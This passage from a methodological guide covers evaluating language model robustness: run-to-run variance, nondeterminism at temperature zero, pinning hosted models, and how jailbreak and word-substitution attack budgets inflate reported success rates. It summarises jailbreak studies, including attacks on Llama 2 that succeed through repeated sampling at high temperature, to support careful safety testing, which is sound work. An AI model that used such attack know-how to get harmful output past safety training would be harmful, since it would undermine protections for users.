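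Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K, so ten runs reduce it from 4.8 points to 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests and used three for their larger ones. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs. For ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, the formula gives a single run a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. A team that can choose its test should prefer a longer one, since extra questions reduce seed variation and cover more material.

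### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but in practice the same request often still produces different text because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. BF16, a 16-bit format in common use for running language models, has no value between 1 and 1.0078125, so anything in between rounds to one or the other. In Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an example adds the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

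- Starting with the two small numbers gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway point of about 1.0039 and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Starting with 0.0016 and 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1.

FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same total for both orders here. FP32 sums can also depend on order, but the differences are far smaller.

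A language model calculates its token probabilities from a huge number of such sums. The order of addition within a sum can depend on how many requests the server is handling, because servers process requests from different users together in batches. With a large batch, each processor core can calculate a complete sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine the subtotals, which changes the order. Users can't see or control how many other requests arrive at the same time as theirs.

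This explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU), which Thinking Machines Lab disputes. A GPU that repeatedly multiplies the same two matrices returns exactly the same result each time, even though it runs many threads at once. When a model generates text, the order of its calculations doesn't normally depend on which thread finishes first. If the server receives exactly the same batch, it returns exactly the same output.

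Most rounding differences don't change the text, because they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On different hardware or with a different batch size, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. That word became part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the response could differ too.

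Thinking Machines Lab showed this effect by sending the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU, with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

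### How much scores move at temperature zero

Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the number of different texts is a poor measure of the effect on a score. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured scores directly in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15%.

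Individual answers varied more than the totals. In ten runs on unchanged questions, with solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 99.6% of questions about following directions, but to only 50% of college mathematics questions. A team that compares one clean run with one perturbed run would wrongly attribute such changes to the perturbation. Repeating the clean run shows how many answers change without any perturbation.

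The five models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. Atil and colleagues also had no access to the hosted servers, so they could only guess at the cause. Their guess fits the batching explanation. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic.

Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across these combinations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16.

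| Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, 30 questions | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| MATH500, 500 questions | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three questions, which is another reason to avoid very small tests. On MATH500, over 90% of this model's responses in BF16 diverged at some point between combinations, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but the BF16 score varied by only about a point. Two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Longer responses have more places where two tokens can be nearly tied, and Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs were less consistent.

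Refusal tests also show unstable text but a fairly stable average. When Zhang and colleagues repeated greedy runs on open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, only 12 to 58% of responses matched exactly, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The study's main measure is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. According to the supplement, this difference moved by at most 1 percentage point between runs, but the main text gives a range of 1 to 6 points, so the cancellation may be less complete than the supplement suggests.

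Some of those changed verdicts may come from the judge, GPT-5-mini, a hosted model whose output can also vary. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues had it judge unmodified responses again, and the new verdicts differed from the recorded ones by up to 4 points. To separate the judge's variation from that of the tested models, a team can save the responses and run the judge on them twice.

### Making output repeatable, and what it costs

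A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can use software that keeps the order of addition the same at every batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, both have a mode that does this.

To turn on batch invariance in vLLM, the user sets the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the models tested, including several from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. It warns that the feature may slow the server but gives no figure. The feature supports NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (a version number for the chip's design) and some AMD and Intel hardware. Earlier vLLM documentation listed 9.0 as the minimum, so a team with older GPUs should check the documentation for its installed version.

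The flag `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns on SGLang's deterministic mode. In September 2025, its developers reported an average slowdown of 34.35%, with most results between 25% and 45%, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. Their hardest test mixed prompts of different lengths in random batches. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. At the time, the deterministic mode supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. SGLang's later documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

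These slowdowns are smaller than in the original demonstration, where Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model in 26 seconds with the normal software and in 42 to 55 seconds with the new kernels. For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, even doubling the running time is usually acceptable.

Both programs can also repeat a run exactly at temperatures above zero if every request includes a seed. Ordinary random sampling can give different results when the batch changes, even with a fixed seed. SGLang prevents this by generating the randomness for each request from that request's own seed. A team can therefore sample at the temperature a deployed model would use and still let others reproduce the output.

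The mode is worth checking on the model under test. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a student report, tested vLLM's first version of the feature and found that the output of every small model tested still depended on the batch. The report didn't test the model for which the developers claimed success, and the software has changed since, so this is weak evidence about the current version. A team can easily check by sending a question alone, then together with 7 others, then with 63 others, and comparing the outputs character by character.

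Higher precision is another remedy. Running a model in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged. FP32 kept results nearly constant across different GPUs, whereas the batch-invariant kernels aren't guaranteed to give the same output on different hardware or software versions. Two teams with different machines may therefore get closer results in FP32, but they would be testing the model in a format that its users may not be running.

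Neither remedy makes a greedy score more representative. If "know" and "have" are nearly tied, a deterministic server will always pick the same one, but rounding still determines which, and that choice may change the final answer. Repeated runs on such a server give the same score, which can look like precision. To see the real spread, the team has to vary the seed at a temperature above zero.

Repeated runs are the most general remedy because they also work for hosted models, but they require more requests. Ten runs of ARC-Challenge, each with a clean and a changed version of every question, take 23,440 requests. For the reasoning model in the table above, Yuan and colleagues averaged many sampled runs of AIME'24 in each of six hardware and batch configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of these averages across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration and 0.4 points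 with 64. In FP32, it was 0.7 points with 64 runs, so higher precision no longer gave a clear benefit at that number of runs.

### Settings that providers don't accept

With a hosted model, the provider chooses the serving software and the batch size, and may not accept a temperature or a seed. GPT-5 did not accept a temperature in *Audit Without Verification*, but Zhang and colleagues report running GPT-5-mini at temperature zero. The rules may differ between the two models or between interfaces, or intermediate software may have dropped the setting without an error message.

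A provider can apply a sampling setting, reject it or ignore it, and only rejection is obvious. A temperature in a script is therefore weak evidence that the model ran at that temperature. To check whether temperature has an effect, a team can ask the model for something with many possible answers, such as the name of an animal, 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the answers vary equally in both batches, the setting probably does nothing. A team can test seeds in a similar way, by comparing 20 requests that share a seed with 20 that use different seeds.

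Even a provider that applies a seed may return different text for the same request. Atil and colleagues fixed the seed in all their runs and still saw scores change. The seed doesn't control how many other requests share the batch, which can also affect the output. Unless the provider also guarantees batch-independent results, the team should assume the output will vary and measure how much.

Providers can change these rules with each new model, so the team should check the documentation for the exact model on the day of the test and save a copy. When the team can't control a setting, it should write "provider default" in the paper, because leaving the setting out would suggest that nobody had considered it.

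### Greedy decoding or sampling as in deployment

Greedy decoding takes little compute, since a team usually runs each question only once, and it avoids the large variation between seeds. It is also the usual choice in safety testing, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models. They argue that greedy decoding makes models look safer than they are, because deployed chatbots normally sample their responses.

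Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and otherwise complies. Greedy decoding will probably return a refusal, so the test will record no failure. In deployment, about 100 of every 1,000 such requests would succeed. Beyer and colleagues didn't measure the size of this effect. They rely on Scholten and colleagues (2025), who found that models that seem safe under greedy decoding can still produce harmful content a significant share of the time under realistic sampling.

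The argument is convincing for rare failures but not for every robustness score. If the model complied 60% of the time, greedy decoding would probably record a complete failure and make the model look worse than it is. Greedy decoding can also understate accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues generally got better mathematics scores at higher temperatures, so a greedy test would have understated those models' ability. When the score is a drop in accuracy, the direction of the error depends on how many questions are close to a tie between a right and a wrong answer, and on which side of the tie they fall.

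Beyer and colleagues also object that greedy decoding prevents a team from reducing noise by drawing more samples. They describe it as deterministic, but repeated greedy runs by Thinking Machines Lab and by Zhang and colleagues produced different outputs. The objection still holds, because such runs differ only where rounding changes which of several nearly tied tokens is chosen. Averaging them therefore doesn't estimate how often a user would see a failure at the deployed temperature.

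Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs when the budget allows, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. For a robustness benchmark, the main result should usually come from sampling at the settings users will get, because the purpose is to predict how well the model will handle their typos. Greedy decoding is adequate for quick checks during development, such as testing whether a new version of the perturbation generator has changed the results. It is also a reasonable fallback when the budget covers only one run per question.

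Reporting the greedy drop alongside the sampled one takes only one extra run of each version of the test. If the greedy drop is 2 points and the sampled drop is 8, the typos are probably lowering the probability of many right answers that are still the most likely. A slightly stronger perturbation could then cause a much larger greedy drop.

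## Pinning the model and its software

A team can fix the questions and the sampling settings and still not know exactly what it tested. The behavior of a model such as "Llama 3.3 70B" or "GPT-5.4" depends on its weights, the software that runs them, and any text or filters the provider adds. Each of these can differ between two teams, or change from one week to the next, while the model's name stays the same.

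### What a model name leaves open

Hosted models have two kinds of name. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so the model can change even if the team's code doesn't. A dated snapshot is supposed to stay fixed until the provider retires it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used both an alias, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, and a snapshot, `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`. It also used `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has no date, so a team would need to check the provider's documentation to find out whether it is fixed.

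When a hosting company retires a model, it may redirect requests to another model instead of returning an error. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detected the switch by querying the API and then confirmed it in the company's public changelog. A benchmark script that requested the old model would have kept running and reported scores for the new one.

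Providers also put other software around the model, such as a safety filter that may block a question before the model receives it or replace the model's answer. An accuracy test then counts the item as wrong, and a safety test counts it as a refusal, though the model may have had no part in either result. If the provider returns a separate code for blocked requests, the team should save that code and count those items separately.

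A chatbot adds more layers of software around the model. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat pages and through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' instructions, or changing the sampling and reasoning settings, did not reliably close the gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each pair used identical weights, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models. Either way, a drop in accuracy measured through an API is weak evidence of a similar drop in the chatbot of the same name.

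### Chat templates, system messages and quantization

A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model receives. It surrounds each message with special tokens that mark where the message begins and ends and who wrote it. The model learned from text in this layout, so a missing marker or misplaced space often makes its answers worse without causing an error.

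A system message contains instructions placed before the user's first message. Some templates insert a default one when the team supplies none. If that default includes today's date, the prompt changes every day.

Quantization lowers the precision of the stored weights. In int8, an 8-bit format with only 256 possible values, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 GB of memory instead of the 16 GB it needs in BF16, but its weights differ slightly from the ones the developer released.

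Beyer and colleagues measured how much these details matter by running one attack on the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under six setups. The attack serves as a fixed test of 100 harmful requests, and a request counts as a success if any of many attempts works. The input filter discards inputs that no user could type.

| Template | Input filter | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
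| Meta's recommended template | Strict | BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | BF16 | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template | Filter from a public implementation | BF16 | 78% |
| Meta's recommended template | Non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 73% |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | int8 | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of these set-ups. The success rate ranges from 71% to 85% with a system message but is 47% without one, and a reader who saw only the 47% figure would think the model much safer.

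Most of the gaps among the first five rows could be chance, because with 100 requests, a score near 77% has a standard deviation of about 4 points from the choice of requests alone. The 30-point gap from removing the system message is too large to explain this way. The int8 model's success rate differs by 6 points from that of the matching BF16 row. Beyer and colleagues report a 14% lower success rate for the int8 model, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which used a different template.

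In a second experiment, a single whitespace token had a similar effect. Llama-2-7B-chat starts every response with this token, and the same attack succeeded on 91% of requests when the test code accounted for it and on 63% when it did not. The token disappears when software converts the output to readable text, so nobody would notice the mistake in a transcript. A team can catch such errors by printing the token IDs of one complete prompt and response and comparing them with the developer's own example.

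This attack depends on exact token sequences, so a typo test may be less sensitive to the template. A template error also affects both the clean score and the changed score, so part of it may cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. But Brittlebench's conflicting padding results for Llama 3.1 8B probably come from a change in prompting or scoring, so it is risky to rely on this cancellation.

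### The same weights from different providers

Many companies host the same open-weight models, but they don't all run them the same way. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes each request to one of these companies. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", to 96 endpoints, four times each. Each endpoint was one provider's version of one of 13 open models. Providers declared precisions from BF16 down to 4-bit formats, and some declared none.

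On 22 of the 96 endpoints, the answers differed detectably from those of the same model's other providers. Eighteen of the 22 still resembled the claimed model more than any other, but four did not. One of those four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, served Gemma 4, a model from a different developer, and identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked.

Outright substitution was therefore rare, but less obvious differences were common. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on none at three, and on 38% at one. Two teams could request this model by the same name with default settings and end up comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one.

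Templates also differ between providers. Parikh cites a scan by AgentProv, another auditing project, which found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official chat template. Some of these added their own system messages. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers of the same model also offer different context windows, the maximum length of text a model can take in, which matters for tests that pad their prompts or include many solved examples. According to experiments cited in *API-TAIL* (2026), a different serving program can change the output even when the weights and sampling settings are the same.

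The number of input tokens billed can reveal added text, because providers usually charge for every input token. Parikh asked a range of models "What is today's date?" with no system message. The bill was for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so something had added over a thousand tokens to the question sent to Grok 4.7. This check misses text that isn't billed. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date with only 11 input tokens billed, so it must have got the date from something outside the billed input.

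Older results on provider differences are mixed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta released and found that 11 differed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a chapter on JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark of 100 harmful requests, on which scores from hosted and local runs reportedly differed by at most 1 to 3 points. The two findings are compatible, since output can change detectably without changing a score much.

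A team that uses a gateway should set the reasoning mode explicitly, choose one provider, and turn off automatic switching to others. Otherwise the gateway may send the clean questions to one provider and the changed questions to another.

### How often endpoints change

Endpoints also change over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. None appeared on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. The changes are only suspected because no provider confirmed any. Two of the companies the team contacted declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

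The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a single endpoint has about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week test. If changes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one of six endpoints changes during a month-long test is about 35%. The later study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a higher rate, with changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, but it used a different method and a different selection of endpoints.

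Providers sometimes change a model's behavior by accident. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who ran a robustness test in those weeks could have recorded the right model name and still gotten scores distorted by the bugs.

Safety results are also hard to reproduce because providers have good reason to fix the failures that a benchmark publishes. After JailbreakBench released its successful test inputs, their success rate on GPT models reportedly fell to about 5%. A team that measured 5% later would not have shown that the original rate was wrong, because it would have tested a changed system.

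### Testing an endpoint for changes

A team can test for changes by sampling answers to a small, fixed set of prompts before and after the main run and comparing the two batches. Answers vary at temperatures above zero even when nothing has changed, so the team can use a permutation test to estimate how often that variation alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

In this invented example, a team sends three prompts ten times before the benchmark and ten times after it:

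| Prompt | Before | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fruit | apple 8, mango 2 | apple 3, mango 7 | 0.5 |
| Name a color | blue 9, green 1 | blue 5, green 5 | 0.4 |
| Name a metal | iron 7, gold 3 | iron 4, gold 6 | 0.3 |

The distance for each prompt is:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share before − share after|

For the first prompt, this is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5. The mean over the three prompts is 0.4.

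If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary. The team therefore pools the 20 answers to each prompt, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the mean distance. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the mean distance is at least as large as the real one:

p = shuffles with a mean distance of 0.4 or more ÷ all shuffles

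Here about 140 of the 10,000 shuffles reach 0.4, so p is about 0.014. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that the team chose beforehand, so it concludes that the endpoint has changed. Tested alone, the prompts give p-values of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.37, so no single prompt would have been enough. Adding prompts makes the test more sensitive. Checking more endpoints produces more false alarms, about one for every 20 unchanged endpoints at this threshold.

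A real check needs more than three prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25, with an average of ten samples each, and compared 50-token passages by counting the positions at which two texts matched. In simulations, the median chance of detecting a change such as quantization was 77%, so a test of this size would miss a fair number of real changes. Longer responses rarely match word for word, so in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar score how similar pairs of responses are. They then compare the scores of pairs from the same batch with those of pairs drawn from two different batches.

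The prompts also affect how small a change the test can detect. If a prompt makes the model answer "apple" every time, only a large change to the model will alter the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead looked for very short prompts on which two tokens nearly tied at temperature zero, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie. With five such prompts and three samples of each, their test was about as sensitive as one that reads token probabilities. The test is even simpler when a provider returns those probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the first output token, at a cost of about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned the probabilities.

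Server load can affect output through batching, so both sets of outputs should cover the same hours of the day. It also helps to collect two sets before the benchmark and compare them. If those two differ, the test is probably detecting ordinary variation in the service.

A positive result doesn't identify what changed or whether it affected the score. The team should then repeat part of the benchmark, including some clean questions. From the start, it can also send the clean and changed versions of each question close together, so that an endpoint update affects both. If all the clean questions run in March and all the changed ones in April, an update between the two will look like a loss of robustness.

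### Four ways to pin a model

A team has the most control when it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open-weight models for research partly because a saved version remains available. The team should publish a hash, or checksum, of each model file, including the chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because these are often stored separately from the weights. It should also report the version of the serving software.

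For a hosted commercial model, a dated snapshot is the closest substitute for pinned weights. It is much better than an alias, but the provider can still change the serving software, the filters or the text it adds to prompts, and outsiders can't hash the weights. Testing the endpoint before and after the run gives some evidence of whether the system changed.

An open-weight reference model, run locally alongside the hosted one, works as a control. If the hosted model's drop grows from 4 points in May to 9 in September while the reference model's stays at 6, the test set and harness are unlikely to be the cause, so the team can look for a change at the provider. If both models' drops rise by 5 points, the team should check its own code first. A later team can also re-run the reference model when the hosted one is no longer available.

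Evaluators should record the dates on which each run starts and ends, which takes almost no effort. When a model is called through an alias, these dates are often the only clue to which version was tested. They also let readers check the provider's changelog for updates or outages during the run.

### After a model is retired

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can re-run the test on it, but the team can still claim that the endpoint with that name gave these outputs on these dates. If the team saved the outputs, others can score them again, recalculate the drop and count the flips. But unless the team ran the test more than once, they can't tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from a temporary fault at the provider.

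The successor model needs its own test. A smaller drop in its score would neither refute the old figure nor show that the provider made the model more robust, since the surrounding software may also have changed. Other teams can still test a broader claim, such as "typos lower the scores of models of this kind", on newer models, but they can't use those models to check the exact size of the old model's drop. Any later paper that cites the figure should give the snapshot and the date.

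## Setting the attack budget

The attack budget is everything a robustness test may use on one question when it searches for inputs on which a model fails. A search allowed 1,000 attempts per question will usually find more failures than one allowed ten, even with the same model, questions and sampling settings. Many papers report only part of this budget. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature on attacks and found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often lacked the calculation.

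### What a budget contains

A full description of a budget covers at least six things:

- Queries: how many inputs the search may send to the model under test.
- Samples per query: how many responses it may draw for each input. Ten inputs with five responses each give the search 50 chances to succeed.
- Edits: what the search may change, and by how much. A rule might allow only synonyms, for example, and only two per sentence.
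- Restarts: how many times the search may begin again from the original input.
- Computation: the work done on the team's own machines, including any helper models that write or check candidate inputs.
- Access: whether the search sees only the model's text, its token probabilities as well, or the weights themselves.

A small change to the rule on edits can greatly increase the number of candidates an attack has to search. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered sentences as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words in the sentence and T is the number of possible substitutes for each word. A ten-word sentence with two substitutes per word has 59,048 altered versions. With four substitutes per word, it has 9,765,624, about 165 times as many.

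A success rate measured under one budget is a point on a curve that rises as the budget grows. Without the rest of the curve, a reader can't tell whether a rate of 30% is close to the maximum or would reach 90% with ten times as many attempts. The reader also can't compare it with a rate from another paper, because the two curves may cross.

### One attempt or many

The simplest budget is a number of attempts, K. Suppose a model fails a certain item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through one attempt without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through all K is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

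best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Here, "success" means that the search made the model fail. One-shot success is the same quantity at K = 1, which is p.

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of K can matter. Model A fails each item with probability 0.05. Model B fails a tenth of the items with probability 0.5 and never fails the rest.

| Attempts per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
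| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

The models show no difference in a one-shot test, but A appears more than six times as vulnerable in a best-of-20 test. Both results are correct, because the models are equally reliable on average for users who ask each question once, while A is much worse against someone who can keep trying.

The one-shot average isn't enough to calculate the best-of-K rate. From Model A's average of 5%, the formula gives a best-of-20 rate of 64%, which is the highest rate a model with that average can have. The lowest is 5%, for a model that always fails the same 5% of the items. Only results for each item over repeated attempts can narrow this range.

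The formula also assumes that attempts can differ, so it doesn't apply to greedy decoding on a deterministic server. It doesn't apply to a search that learns from its earlier attempts either, because p changes during the search. For such a search, the team has to measure the curve directly.

### A best-of-392 rate against a one-shot rate

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two methods of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were based on different numbers of responses per request. For the 0.89, Huang and colleagues drew 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response, and only that one was judged. For the 0.31, they drew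 one response per request.

The first figure is therefore roughly the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, and the second is the success rate for a single attempt. If each attempt at a request has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so almost any method would look strong when given that many attempts. The new method might still have done better than GCG if both had been given the same number. GCG went through 500 candidate inputs for each request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of them.

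They then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat models with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request under every combination of settings and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, which produced about 250,000 responses per model. This let them calculate both a one-shot and a best-of-49 rate for each combination.

For the 13B model, one-shot success stayed near 0.2 under most settings and moved away from that level only at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 success rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but many others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average. Over 49 attempts, however, a request with a 2% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 63% of the time, so the requests that gained a small chance raised best-of-49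 success.

Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. For the 13B model, most of the apparent effect came from counting the best of many attempts. The 7B model's single-attempt success rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves probably had some effect on that model.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than simple repetition. Chu and colleagues had earlier evaluated 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request but allowing only one for the baseline, which used the unaltered requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88, while most of the other methods stayed below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each of the 160 unaltered requests 50 attempts at temperature 2.0, the success rate reached 0.83.

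The 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues say so, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. A judge that sometimes counts a harmless response as a success also has 50 chances to do so, and some of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. Still, repetition alone may account for most of the rise from 0.31 to 0.88, so the rise is poor evidence for an attack method.

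Many papers call best-of-K success "Top-1", but the term has at least two meanings. Suppose two prompt templates each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, with no overlap. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any template works, which gives 80%. The paper on GPTFuzzer, another attack tool, uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best template, which gives 40%. The second figure will be too high if the team chooses the best template using the same requests it reports results on. Choosing the template on one set of requests and scoring it on another removes this bias.

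### The same problem in 2020

Comparisons had the same fault when most of this research concerned classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Attacks searched for near-synonyms to swap in until the classifier put the text in a different category. Papers often introduced a new search method together with new rules for acceptable substitutes, so readers couldn't tell which had raised the attack's success rate.

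Yoo and colleagues separated the two by running each search method under the same three sets of rules. The sets differed in the source of their substitutes (GloVe word embeddings and the dictionaries HowNet and WordNet) and somewhat in their checks on meaning. The table gives results for three of the methods on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with no query limit. The classifier was BERT, an early language model. Each cell shows the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful search.

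| Search method | GloVe rules | HowNet rules | WordNet rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 33.2%, 187 | 92.3%, 344 | 55.3%, 232 |
| Beam search | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

Changing only the rules takes the particle swarm method from 47.2% to 96.6%. Word ranking, which uses the fewest queries of the three methods, does better under the HowNet rules than particle swarm does under the GloVe rules, with about a sixtieth as many queries. A paper that compared those two results would have wrongly credited word ranking with a large improvement.

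When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, the ranking of the search methods depended on the limit. On both sets of reviews, word ranking led at small budgets, but the slower methods overtook it at larger ones. On a third test, which uses pairs of short sentences, word ranking did not lead at small budgets. A claim that one search method is the best therefore needs to specify both the budget and the test.

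TextFooler, the word-replacing algorithm mentioned earlier, had a higher published success rate than an older attack, GeneticAttack, but it also had looser rules. It accepted substitutes with a similarity to the original word as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both searches on 1,000 film reviews under identical rules. With TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. With stricter rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's published advantage must therefore have come from its looser rules rather than a better search.

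It is less certain that GeneticAttack's search is better. It used over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler under the looser rules and over 160 times as many under the stricter ones, so the comparison matched the rules but not the number of queries. Another table in the same paper lists TextFooler's rate on the film reviews as 86.6% instead of 91.1%, a discrepancy larger than the gap between the two searches.

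Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, then tightened the thresholds for allowed edits until readers agreed, on average, that they did. They also added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the success rate of the TextFooler attack fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, because most of the original successes had depended on edits that the stricter rules excluded.

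A written rule may also fail to exclude what it should. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that the usual checks on meaning and grammar were "highly insufficient" for catching invalid replacements. For example, attacks that took synonyms from WordNet ignored the word's sense in the sentence, so they could replace "bank" in a sentence about a river with a word for a financial institution.

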